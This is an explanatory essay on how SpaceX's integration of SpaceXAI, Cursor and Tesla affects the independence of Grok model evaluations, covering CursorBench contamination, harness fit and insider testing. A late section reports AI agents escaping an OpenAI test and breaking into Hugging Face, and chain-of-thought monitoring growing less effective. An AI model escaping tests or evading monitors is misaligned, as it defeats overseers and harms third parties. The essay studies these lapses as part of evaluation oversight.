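# How vertical integration affects the independence of AI model evaluations

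## What makes an evaluation independent, and what a vertically integrated developer is

Grok 4.5 is a large language model, a program that generates text and computer code, released publicly on 8 July 2026. It was developed by SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence unit of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. SpaceXAI trained it with Cursor, a San Francisco company that makes a coding assistant for programmers, using Cursor's data. Engineers at SpaceX and at Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs, then used the model in a private beta before its release. Cursor also helped distribute the model to the public. According to Axios' *Scoop*, customers on all of Cursor's plans could use it inside Cursor's product from release day.

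In vertical integration, one group controls several stages of a product's making and use. For an AI model, these stages include data, training, testing and first deployment. In *xAI*, a profile for investors from January 2026, Zou contrasts vertically integrated model developers with "pure play" developers. Integrated developers control their own data sources, hardware strategy, distribution and end products, while pure play developers earn their money from subscriptions and fees for access to their models. Zou makes a commercial case for integration, arguing that a group's other products help to pay for training and that its existing users cost little to reach. He also describes Musk's social network X as a testing ground for earlier Grok models, where the developer could refine its work with a limited group of paying subscribers.

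### Three kinds of test

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Most capability tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In a coding benchmark, for instance, the tester gives the model a faulty program and a harness, the software that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. The model edits the program, an automatic check runs the result, and the score is the share of tasks that pass. Although the score is calculated mechanically, the tester uses judgment in choosing the tasks, the harness, the number of attempts, and which competitors appear in the chart.

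Safety tests check whether a model does things it should not, such as helping with an attack or deceiving its user. Much of this work is red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. A reported failure is definite evidence of a weakness, but when a red team reports none, readers can rarely tell whether the model is robust or the team stopped looking early.

In a user trial, people use the model for their own work. When those people work for the developer or its affiliates (companies linked to it by ownership, common control or a pending acquisition), the trial is an internal beta. The tasks are real, unlike those in most benchmarks, but they aren't fixed in advance, and rival models may not have been tested on them. The evidence consists of bug reports, usage figures and opinions.

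Different kinds of test find different problems. In *FLARE-AI*, a study of how people report flaws in AI systems, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that benchmarks allow standardised comparison, but argue that many high-impact risks come to light through red teaming, security testing and the investigation of failures in deployed systems. They add that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, especially in settings that nobody anticipated during development. Rocket and car engineers will try things that no benchmark contains, but their work covers only a few of the settings in which the public uses a general-purpose model.

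### First, second and third parties

A first-party evaluation is one by the developer. A second-party evaluation is one by someone the developer contracts, and a third-party evaluation is one by someone with no such tie. (In quality assurance, where the terms are older, "second party" usually means a customer who inspects a supplier's goods.)

An affiliate's engineers are hard to place on this scale. If "tie" covers ownership and shared management as well as contracts, they fall somewhere between first and second party, depending on how close the link is. If it covered only contracts, they could count as a third party, because they do not work for the unit that built the model and may have no testing contract with the developer. The term would then be useless, since a third party is supposed to have nothing to lose from a bad result.

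The scale records a relationship, but not what an evaluator in that relationship is able to do. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers a more demanding definition, under which an evaluation is independent when the evaluators can exercise "methodological and interpretive judgement" and communicate their findings without undue influence. That influence may come from the developer or from whoever supplies the infrastructure for the test: computing power, access to the model, test data, scoring tools, and the funding and agreements that keep these available.

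Adan and colleagues also require an evaluator to have the operational capability to run and repeat tests, and the institutional continuity to keep assessing models over time. They treat all these conditions as necessary, but point out that an evaluator can meet some without meeting others. For example, an evaluator may publish freely but depend on precarious infrastructure, or have ample equipment but face restrictions on its methods or findings.

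Repetition matters because a few clean attempts cannot rule out a substantial failure rate. If a model misbehaves in a fixed share *p* of attempts, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Values of *p* remain plausible, at the usual 95% level, until this probability drops below 0.05, which gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*. Thirty clean attempts therefore leave open a failure rate of nearly 10%, while 3,000 lower the limit to 0.1%. An outsider who can run only thirty attempts may have too little evidence to publish a useful result, even with complete freedom to publish. Continuity matters because models change fast. SpaceXAI and Cursor had released Grok 4.6 by mid-August, about five weeks after Grok 4.5. At that pace, an evaluator who needs two months is always testing the previous model.

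Affiliates tend to do better than outsiders on both further conditions. Their engineers usually have generous access and computing power, and they will still be there for the next release, whereas Adan and colleagues found that many outside evaluators depend on infrastructure that others control. Affiliates are weakest on the core of the definition. Adan and colleagues ask, among other things, whether evaluators can publish without restriction and attack a model without risking their access to it. An employee under an ordinary confidentiality agreement cannot publish without restriction.

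The definition sets no threshold for "undue", so two readers can agree on all the facts about a tester and still disagree about whether it is independent. If continuity is necessary, the definition also seems too strict, because it excludes a lone researcher who finds one serious flaw, publishes it and moves on, even though working on only one finding doesn't make the researcher more subject to influence. It is clearer to keep "independence" for the freedom to choose methods, interpret results and publish them, and to treat capability and continuity as what makes that freedom useful.

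### Competence and adversarial intent

Independence is also distinct from competence, the skill to run a test properly, and from adversarial intent, the wish to make the model fail. An evaluator can have any one of these without the others. A hobbyist with no ties to the developer may misconfigure the harness and publish far too low a score. A developer's own red team can be expert and relentless and still need permission to publish. Rival companies would be glad to see the model fail, but their own sales give them a reason to bias the result. A careful academic who runs a standard benchmark may have no interest in breaking the model, and will miss flaws that only an attacker would find. Longpre and colleagues list independence as one of several things that outside experts contribute, along with wider subject knowledge, new approaches to finding flaws, and speed.

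Events inside Musk's companies in the spring of 2026 suggest that employees can judge their group's model critically without feeling free to do so publicly. Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reports that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok for technical work because rival tools were more effective, and that some staff in the AI division wrote code with Claude, made by the competitor Anthropic. Common ownership did not stop them from judging Grok poor and acting on that judgement. This counts against assuming that in-house testers always favour their company's model, although it concerns earlier Grok models and everyday use, where a bad tool wastes the user's time. Bloomberg's sources spoke anonymously, however, which suggests that they did not feel free to say the same thing under their own names.

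### SpaceX, xAI, Cursor and Tesla

Musk founded xAI, the original developer of Grok, in 2023. xAI bought X in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI effective 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market flotation, accounts for both purchases as transactions "between entities under common control". By July the unit had become SpaceXAI. Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* reports that Grok 4.5 was the first Grok model under the new name and the first that the unit trained with Cursor.

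SpaceX's link with Cursor began as a contract. In April 2026, SpaceX agreed to a $10 billion collaboration with an option to buy the company later in the year for $60 billion (Fortune, 2026). On 16 June, the week after its shares began trading, SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor and said the two companies had been "jointly training" a model for the past few months, according to The National (2026). The purchase was still pending when Grok 4.5 came out. Quartz (2026) described an all-stock deal due to close in the third quarter, while Axios wrote as if SpaceX had already acquired the company. The deal closed on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing cited in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026). On release day, Cursor was therefore still legally a separate company, but its owners expected payment in SpaceX shares and had an obvious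 interest in a successful launch.

Tesla has its own Nasdaq listing, shareholders and board. Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, an amendment to its annual report for 2025, names Musk as the company's chief executive since 2008 and its largest shareholder. The SpaceX prospectus puts his Tesla holding at about 20%. He is also chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX, and held 85.1% of the votes there before the company went public. Ira Ehrenpreis, a venture capitalist, sits on both boards.

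Tesla also owns a small stake in SpaceX. It agreed in January 2026 to invest $2 billion in xAI. SpaceX's takeover of xAI converted Tesla's right to xAI stock into a right to SpaceX stock, and SpaceX issued the shares on 12 March, according to filings cited in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla’s $2 Billion xAI Bet Just Got Folded Into SpaceX* (2026). After a share split, Tesla held 18,990,195 shares, less than 1% of SpaceX's Class A stock. xAI bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026, while its revenue from Tesla in those periods was $2 million and $1 million. The January investment came with a framework agreement for evaluating possible AI collaborations (Electrek, 2026), and Grok was already in use across Tesla's fleet of cars by then (Fortune, 2026).

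Tesla supplies the group that develops Grok, uses its products and owns a small stake in it, but Musk is probably the most important tie between them. The shareholding alone would hardly influence an engineer's opinion of a coding tool, but a chief executive who has publicly staked his reputation on the model might. Tesla's board examined its directors' investments in one another's companies and concluded that none was material enough to impede the independent judgement of Ehrenpreis and four others. That review applied stock exchange rules on directors, which do not cover engineers who try out an affiliate's model.

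With these facts each group of engineers has a place on the scale:

| Testers | Tie to SpaceXAI on 8 July 2026 | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX engineers | Employees of the parent company | First party |
| Cursor engineers | Employees of the training partner, with a purchase agreed but not closed | Second party in law, first party in substance |
| Tesla engineers | Employees of a separate listed company with the same chief executive, a shared director, a small shareholding and supply contracts | Second party at best |

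Cursor's entry changed on 14 August, but its engineers' daily work did not necessarily change, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on legal status. Tesla's entry may change as well. Tesla and SpaceX have formed special committees to explore a merger, which Musk called "a good idea", Sinkewicz reported in October in *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'* (2026). The companies' filings showed no agreed terms by 8 November, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026).

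### What integration adds to self-testing

Other large developers are also vertically integrated. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs and builds the models into its search engine, office software and phones. Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, develops the Qwen models, runs them on its own cloud and builds them into its shopping and workplace apps. In both cases the chain runs mostly within one listed parent, so an employee who tries out a new model is clearly a first-party tester. Musk's chain crosses company boundaries, so employees trying out a model can look like outside customers adopting it. An integrated group can still give up some control over testing. Alibaba has published the weights (the numerical parameters) of many Qwen models, so outsiders can run them on their own machines without asking permission.

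The groups also have financial ties to one another. Google's parent, Alphabet, owns SpaceX shares and reported material gains on them in mid-2026 (Usvyatsky, 2026, *Tesla's Investment in SpaceX*). Axios reported that SpaceXAI leases computing capacity to both Google and Anthropic.

Every developer, integrated or not, tests its own models and decides which results to publish. Integration removes some of the separate parties further along the supply chain. A developer without affiliates buys data from suppliers who have no part in its tests, and sells to customers who can try the model and switch to a competitor if they are dissatisfied. For Grok 4.5, Cursor supplied data, helped with training and sold the finished model, and it also maintains its own benchmark, CursorBench.

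Averaging several tests improves precision less when their errors are correlated. If three tests each measure a model's quality with an error of variance σ², and any two of the errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + 2ρ)/3. With unrelated errors (ρ = 0), the average has a third of the variance of a single test, which is why agreement among separate evaluators is useful. If ρ = 0.8 because the tests share data, assumptions and management, the average has 87% of the variance of a single test, so three results are only slightly more precise than one. The 0.8 is illustrative, since there is no measurement of ρ for SpaceXAI's chain. The actual value could be much lower if engineers at SpaceX and Tesla judge a tool mainly by whether it saves them time, as the staff who preferred Claude in the spring seem to have done.

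## When training data and test tasks come from the same group

Shared data is the most direct cause of correlated errors across separate tests. A model trained on the material that supplies the test tasks scores higher than it would on comparable tasks from elsewhere, and every other test built on that material repeats the error. The increase may come from leaked test material, practice on the same kind of task, or practice with the same tools. Its cause matters as much as its size, because practice can make a model much more useful to users, while leaked answers do not help them.

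### Leakage, distribution fit and harness fit

A language model learns to predict its training text, so if that text includes a benchmark's tasks and their solutions, the model may later reproduce a solution instead of working it out. This is leakage, the most straightforward form of contamination. In a milder form, the training text contains the code around a task but not the solution. The model still has to work out the solution, but it has already learned what the files do and where to look.

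Distribution fit can occur without any test task leaking into the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model on records of how one coding tool's customers phrase their requests, which programming languages they use and which changes they accept, then tests it on new requests from the same customers. The model has trained on many requests similar to the test tasks, while a competitor's model has not.

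Harness fit arises during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. A model trained in the harness later used to score it learns how to call the tools, what their error messages mean and when to stop, while a model trained with other tools wastes steps on small mistakes. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, argues that the components around a model can shift its score about as much as a new model generation does.

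A tester can tell these effects apart by changing one part of the test at a time and watching what happens to the extra points:

| Source of the extra points | New tasks from the same users | Tasks from other users | Same tasks, different harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Disappear | Disappear | Remain |
| Distribution fit | Remain | Shrink | Mostly remain |
| Harness fit | Remain | Remain | Shrink |

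The mild form of leakage is an exception, because new tasks written in the same codebase still benefit from it.

### What a leak does to a score

Let *c* be the share of a benchmark's tasks that leaked, *p* the model's success rate on clean tasks and *q* its success rate on leaked ones. The score is then

S = (1 − c)p + cq

Suppose 20% of the test tasks leaked into the training data (c = 0.2), and a model solves 45% of tasks it hasn't seen (p = 0.45) and 90% of leaked ones (q = 0.9). The clean tasks contribute 0.36 to its score and the leaked ones 0.18, so it scores 54% instead of 45%. The inflation is c(q − p), which is nine points here. A stronger model gains less from the same leak because it would have solved many of the leaked tasks anyway. At p = 0.7, with c and q unchanged, the inflation is four points.

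The formula treats every task as either leaked or clean. Tasks for which the model has seen only the surrounding code need a separate term. If 10% of tasks leaked with their solutions (success rate 0.9), 40% leaked only their surrounding code (0.5) and the rest are clean (0.45), the score is 51.5%. Anyone who knows the score, the shares and the other success rates can solve for p, the success rate on clean tasks. With a single class of leaked tasks, p = (S − cq)/(1 − c).

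### How Cursor builds CursorBench

Cursor's engineers use Cursor to write its own code. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes a tool, Cursor Blame, that traces committed code (code saved in the project's permanent record) back to the request that produced it. Each trace gives the benchmark a task and a reference solution. The requests are short and often vague. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes one that contains only a stack trace, the list of function calls a program prints when it crashes, and the word "fix". The model under test receives the codebase and the request and works inside Cursor's harness. AI agents then grade its result.

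Jain makes a reasonable case against public benchmarks. They concentrate on bug fixes and puzzles that developers seldom ask for, and they penalize valid solutions that nobody foresaw. They also take tasks from public repositories, which end up in training data. To limit contamination, Cursor takes "many" of its tasks from its internal codebase and what Jain calls controlled sources, and refreshes the suite every few months.

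Private code helps keep a benchmark's tasks out of a model's training data, but it offers much less protection when the code's owner helps train the model. This was already true of Cursor's own Composer models, and the collaboration with SpaceXAI extended the problem to Grok.

*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a commentary written the day after Cursor unveiled CursorBench in March, describes the benchmark as an internal quality-control tool that had moved into product marketing. A company choosing between versions of its own product wants an accurate score, because an inflated one can lead it to ship the worse version. When the company uses the score in marketing, a high number can help sell the product even if it is inaccurate.

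### The codebase snapshot in Grok 4.5's training data

According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the model's training included trillions of tokens (word fragments) of Cursor data that record how users and coding agents work with codebases and software tools. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) calls this anonymized workflow data. Data without names still contains the users' habits, phrasing and preferred solutions, which produce distribution fit.

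More seriously, Cursor disclosed in a footnote to the same announcement that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally entered the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench. "The exact impact is unclear," Cursor wrote. It had removed the snapshot from the data for future models, was preparing a larger update of the benchmark, and left the CursorBench score out of the launch results. SpaceXAI's model card, dated six days later, has no CursorBench score either.

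The withdrawal was partial. By late July Cursor listed Grok 4.5 on the public leaderboard for CursorBench 3.2, with an asterisk and a note about the snapshot. The model scored 66.7% with its effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before acting, on high. It ranked seventh of 53 configurations, level with Anthropic's Opus 5 at the same setting.

If Grok 4.5 solved 90% of leaked tasks, its 66.7% score would imply a clean score of 64.1% with a tenth of the tasks leaked, 60.9% (around 20th place) with a fifth leaked, and 56.7% (below 30th) with three tenths leaked. These shares are hypothetical. The advantage would be smaller for tasks from commits made after the snapshot, because the snapshot held the surrounding code but not the solution. Cursor has the information to narrow the estimate, since it could score Grok 4.5 separately on those later tasks or on tasks from outside Cursor's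 codebase. The leaderboard gives one combined score per configuration.

### The affiliate as cause and as detector

Integration caused this overlap. Cursor owned the test and was also one of the companies doing the training, so its private code was available for training.

Cursor was also unusually well placed to find the overlap, because no outsider knew what had gone into training or where the test tasks came from. It had some practice in looking for inflated scores, having audited rival models for shortcuts on public benchmarks. It published the problem on release day and gave up a flattering score, while its owners were expecting payment in SpaceX shares. This disclosure counts against the view that affiliates hide awkward facts.

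This is still only one case, and the disclosure did Cursor fairly little harm because the launch page had other benchmark results to show. The public can't see overlaps that an affiliate finds but doesn't disclose, or never looks for, so this case can't show how often affiliates disclose them. It does show that the people who caused a contamination problem may also be in the best position to spot it.

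On 12 August, SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) compared the new model's 69.9% on CursorBench 3.2 with Grok 4.5's 66.7% but omitted the warning about the snapshot. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) made the same comparison without the warning, and attributed the results to evaluations run by Cursor. Hall's *SpaceXAI releases Grok 4.6* also reported the gain without the warning.

The omission may have hurt SpaceXAI, because if the leak inflated Grok 4.5's score but not Grok 4.6's, the real improvement was larger than 3.2 points. The gain was about 12 points on DeepSWE, which another company runs, but 2.8 on APEX-SWE, also an outside benchmark. These facts fit a careless omission at least as well as a deliberate one.

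Grok 4.6 may not have been entirely free of Cursor's code. Grok 4.5 generated worked examples for Grok 4.6's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns by imitating such examples. SpaceXAI used automated checks to filter out problematic examples. If Grok 4.5 had memorised parts of Cursor's code, the examples could still have passed some of it to Grok 4.6, even after Cursor deleted the snapshot. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

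### How testers detect contamination

The most reliable way to check whether training data contains test tasks is to search it for long exact matches with the test and inspect the results. This search misses paraphrased tasks and solutions rewritten with different variable names. Only a party with access to both the training data and the test can run it.

A tester without the training data can probe the model's memory by showing it the start of a task, or just an identifying label, and asking for the solution. If the model reproduces the reference solution word for word, including arbitrary details that no one could deduce, it has almost certainly seen that solution. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, because they increasingly reflected how much a model had encountered the benchmark in training. Jain adds that OpenAI found that frontier models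 could reproduce reference solutions from memory and that nearly 60% of the unsolved problems had flawed tests. A model that fails to reproduce a solution may still have trained on it, since a model can benefit from material it cannot recite.

Testers can also alter the tasks or replace them. Renaming the functions in a program should barely affect a model that understands the code, but it disrupts recall. Comparing scores on old tasks with scores on new ones of similar difficulty can also reveal recall, provided there are enough tasks. With success rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference between two sets of *n* tasks is about √(0.5/n). To distinguish the nine-point inflation in the earlier example from chance at the 95% level, a tester needs roughly 240 tasks in each set.

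Outsiders have the tasks for SWE-bench Verified and can run every check except the search, but they have neither the tasks nor the codebase for CursorBench. The training data is also closed. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* (December 2025) gave xAI 0 for disclosing which usage data it trains on. LLMReference, a benchmark tracker, marks the scores as not independently reproducible in *CursorBench* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also charts CursorBench, but it takes the results from Cursor's leaderboard, so its chart is not an independent measurement.

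The published scores allow some weak, indirect checks. A model that has memorized solutions should lose little when it reasons less. Grok 4.5 lost 3.2 points between high and low effort on version 3.2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lost 10.9. But Opus 5, which has no known leak, lost only 3.9, so a small drop could just as well reflect an efficient model.

Outsiders who write private tests also have difficulty keeping them private. Until 13 July 2026, SpaceXAI's coding tool, Grok Build, uploaded users' entire code repositories, according to tests by cereblab that The Hacker News (2026) reported. The equivalent tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Code and Codex, did not. A repository includes its history, so an evaluator who ran a held-out test through Grok Build may have given SpaceXAI old versions that contained the answers. Nothing indicates that the company trained on the uploads, but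 an evaluator could not have ruled it out, and a test is much less useful when its secrecy is in doubt.

### CursorBench 4.0 and 4.1

Cursor had released its larger update, version 4.0, by September, with longer tasks in editing, investigation, managing jobs and following a design. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September and used version 4.0 in its launch results. SpaceX owned Cursor by then, so the benchmark was first-party in law as well as in substance. On the day the purchase closed, Cursor promised to "help make Grok the world's most useful AI", according to the technology site tbreak.

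Grok did not rank first in the results. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that the model scored 46.3% on version 4.0 at its extra-high setting, compared with 41.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Grok 4.7 ranked 20th of 81 configurations on the full 4.0 leaderboard that Cursor published in the autumn. Version 4.1 later modified the instruction-following problems and extended the time limit. Cursor lists Grok 4.7 at 48.6% on that version, 22nd of 53, with Google's Gemini 4 Neon first at 65.4%.

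| Configuration | Version 3.2 | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, high | 66.7% (snapshot in training) | Not listed | Not listed |
| Grok 4.6, extra high | 70.8% | 41.4% | 44.3% |
| Grok 4.7, extra high | Not listed | 46.3% | 48.6% |
| Composer 2.5 | 56.1% | 27.7% | Not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | 41.7% | 40.9% |
| Opus 5, max | 70.0% | 46.6% | Not listed |

If a benchmark's owner ranks its own model 20th, that is evidence against crude favouritism. It is weaker evidence against inflated scores, because the model could still have gained several points from tasks similar to its training data.

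Scores on versions 3.2 and 4.0 allow a rough comparison between old and new tasks. Every model scored lower on 4.0 because the new tasks are harder, so the useful figure is how much more Grok lost than its rivals. Grok 4.6 lost 29.4 points at extra-high effort, while Opus 5 lost 23.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 25.5 at their maximum settings. Grok 4.6 had led on version 3.2 but ranked behind both on 4.0. One would expect this if Grok had benefited from familiarity with the old tasks.

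A simpler explanation is that version 4.0 has many long tasks, and Grok 4.6 was weak on long tasks in tests that other companies ran. On SWE-Marathon, where each task takes hours, SpaceXAI itself reported 31.9% for Grok 4.6 and 50.0% for Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort also lost 28.9 points between the two versions of CursorBench, nearly as many as Grok. Grok's extra fall is worth noticing but does not establish contamination. It also can't show whether Grok 4.5 was contaminated, because Cursor did not list that model on either new version. Cursor's changelog lists the kinds of problem it added but not the ones it dropped, so an outsider can't tell whether tasks affected by the snapshot are still in use.

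The revision from 4.0 to 4.1 raised some scores and lowered others by several points. Grok 4.7 gained 2.3 points and Gemini 4 Argon, at its high setting, gained 3.6, while Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5, also at high, lost 4.0. Grok was not the only model to gain, but a benchmark's owner can evidently change results through defensible choices, such as the time limit.

The choice of comparison also matters. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that Grok 4.7 cost an average of $4.69 per task on version 4.0, less than GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1, but notes that SpaceX had picked expensive versions of those two. At that cost, Grok 4.7 scored 43.9% on its high setting. Fable 5.1 scored 45.1% on its low setting for $5.44, so Grok 4.7 was 75 cents cheaper per task than a model with a similar score.

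No OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.6 appears on either leaderboard. The market researcher IDC (2026) describes a dispute in which OpenAI has reason to ask whether access through Cursor could help a competitor train on the outputs of OpenAI's models, now that SpaceX controls both Cursor and Grok. IDC says nobody has accused Cursor of misusing those models. It is not known whether the dispute is the reason newer OpenAI models are missing. If it is, SpaceX's ownership has reduced the range of models compared, without anyone at Cursor changing a score.

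### Fit to one's own users

New tasks can fix a leak, but they don't remove distribution fit or harness fit, and a company that makes tools for programmers would be foolish to avoid either. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained Composer 2.5 in a simulated copy of its own harness. When the model called a tool incorrectly, the training process supplied a hint about which calls would have worked. According to the article, users benefit because the model and the software around it work well together, and the improvement is real for someone who uses Composer inside Cursor.

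The same article reports that the ranking changed with the harness. On an index of coding tests by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, Composer 2.5 in Cursor's tool scored 63, behind Opus 4.7 in Claude Code (67) and GPT-5.5 in Codex (65). When the two rivals ran in Cursor's tool, both scored below Composer. The scores inside Cursor are the relevant ones for a customer who has already settled on Cursor, while a customer choosing between whole products needs the scores for each model in its maker's tool.

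CursorBench measures how well a model works in Cursor, which is what a Cursor customer needs to know. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Cursor runs the benchmark on the same infrastructure as its reinforcement learning, with the agent set up exactly as in the product. From Composer 1.5 to Composer 2, scores rose by 17.1 points on CursorBench but by only 7.8 on the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual. The model's fit to Cursor's own setup would produce that difference, but so would a benchmark that is better at separating good models from mediocre ones, which is what Jain claims for CursorBench. Jain cites evidence that CursorBench rankings track developers' responses to models in live use better than public benchmarks do. Those developers are Cursor's users, so the evidence supports CursorBench as a guide to performance in Cursor but doesn't show how well it predicts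 anything else.

This matters to buyers because the model that scores higher on the benchmark may solve fewer of their own tasks. Suppose model X solves 60% of tasks that resemble Cursor's and 45% of all others, while model Y solves 55% of both. X scores higher on a benchmark made of Cursor tasks. If a share *w* of a buyer's tasks resemble Cursor's, X solves 0.60w + 0.45(1 − w) of the buyer's tasks, which exceeds Y's 0.55 only if *w* is above two thirds. The share may be much lower at a bank with decades-old software.

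Anthropic called Cursor an "unusually neutral judge" because it offers every major developer's models alongside its own. The claim has some merit, since Cursor still sells its competitors' models and could lose customers by recommending the wrong one. It has also worked to make those models perform well. According to LLMReference, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.2 says that Cursor attributes part of the model's score to improved prompts and harness changes. Fable 5.2 scored 60.0% on version 4.0, against 51.8% for Fable 5.1. Rival models can therefore benefit from harness fit too, but how much depends partly on the effort that Cursor, a SpaceX company, chooses to put into them.

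## What testers inside the group can see, and what they gain or lose by reporting a problem

Insiders can often see things that outsiders can't, as Cursor did when it found its own codebase in Grok 4.5's training data. They also have more to lose when they report something unwelcome.

### What insiders can see

A developer's own testers can work directly with the model's weights. They can run as many attempts as their computers allow, examine the model's internal activity while it works, and retrain a copy to draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. They also have checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. If the finished model cheats on tests, insiders can use the checkpoints to find when the cheating began and what the model was training on at the time. An outsider with only the finished model can record the cheating but has to guess at the cause.

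OpenAI's staff faced a problem of this sort in 2026. Developers monitor many models by reading the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Korbak had worked on finding out why this monitoring had become less effective on OpenAI's Astra models. An outsider might have measured the decline, but would have needed training records to explain it.

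Insiders can also test versions of a model without safeguards. Developers train most models to refuse dangerous requests, so when a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, an outsider can't tell whether it is incapable of answering or only trained not to. An insider can put the same question to a copy without the refusal training. The answer matters because attackers often get around refusals.

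Insiders can also report a flaw before release, when fixing it may only mean changing a dataset rather than withdrawing a product. If the flaw is dangerous, they can tell the engineers before any attacker hears of it. They don't need to negotiate access, which saves a good part of the time available when a new Grok comes out every five or six weeks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, uses this inside knowledge to argue in its 2025 report on third-party assessment that outside work can complement internal safety processes but cannot replace them. Outsiders can confirm a developer's results, test the same claims by their own methods, or supply expertise and labour that the developer lacks. The Forum considers even confirmation hard, because an outsider needs a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and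 scoring rules, to repeat a test. Some of this may be commercially sensitive.

The Forum is right that outsiders can't do the insiders' job. Its members also benefit from this argument, because under the arrangement it describes, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep they go. Knowing a system well evidently doesn't prevent mistakes, since the Forum also reports that replication often reveals subtle but important problems, such as errors in how the developer ran a test or unrecognised biases in scoring methods.

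*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) concludes that because developers hold the data, the logs and the access to the model, they largely decide what gets assessed, who does it, who pays, what becomes public and how to interpret it.

Within a corporate group, some testers see much more than others. The staff who trained Grok 4.5 could work with its data and checkpoints. Engineers at SpaceX and Tesla took part in a private beta, and nothing public suggests that they could do more than use the model. They had early access and could discuss the model in confidence, but if they found a problem, they were probably no better able than a paying customer to find its cause.

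### Schedules, money and goodwill

Employees may see a problem early, but reporting it helps only if someone acts on it. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned senior executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives answered that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said no additional security protocols followed, in a passage quoted in Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026).

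Better monitoring might well have helped. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later replayed the incident through new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This test somewhat favors the monitors, since engineers who build one after an incident know what it has to catch.

The executives who received the warning also controlled the release schedule. This is common, and it makes reporting a problem awkward for a tester. A delay would definitely set back the person who judges the tester's work, while the reported danger may turn out not to exist. Colleagues who have worked for months towards a launch date may not welcome the report either.

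A separate risk team under its own management is one way to ease this pressure. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the argument for OpenAI's decision to break up such a team: a central team can become the place where staff file warnings without acting on them, and its members sit further from the models. Risk specialists placed in the teams that build the systems are closer to the evidence, but probably also closer to managers with a launch date to meet.

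A company can threaten testers with financial loss if they speak out. In 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, at the risk of losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026). That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter arguing that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

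Even without threats, owning shares can also discourage an employee from reporting a problem, because the employee gains from a successful launch. But shares give the employee a reason to prevent a disaster too, so their overall effect isn't obvious.

### Self-serving judgement

A tester can also reach a convenient conclusion honestly. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that accountants who depend on a client's fees seldom decide to deceive anyone. Their financial interest affects how they read the evidence, usually without their noticing, and small concessions add up over the years. Experiments on paid auditors have tested this idea. If it is right, good character and the threat of punishment will do little to prevent the bias, because people can't choose to stop doing something they are unaware of.

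Many failures in AI tests have an innocent explanation. The harness may have crashed, the task may have been ambiguous, or the grader may have rejected a valid answer. A team that wants a good result will tend to look for such problems when the model fails but not when it passes.

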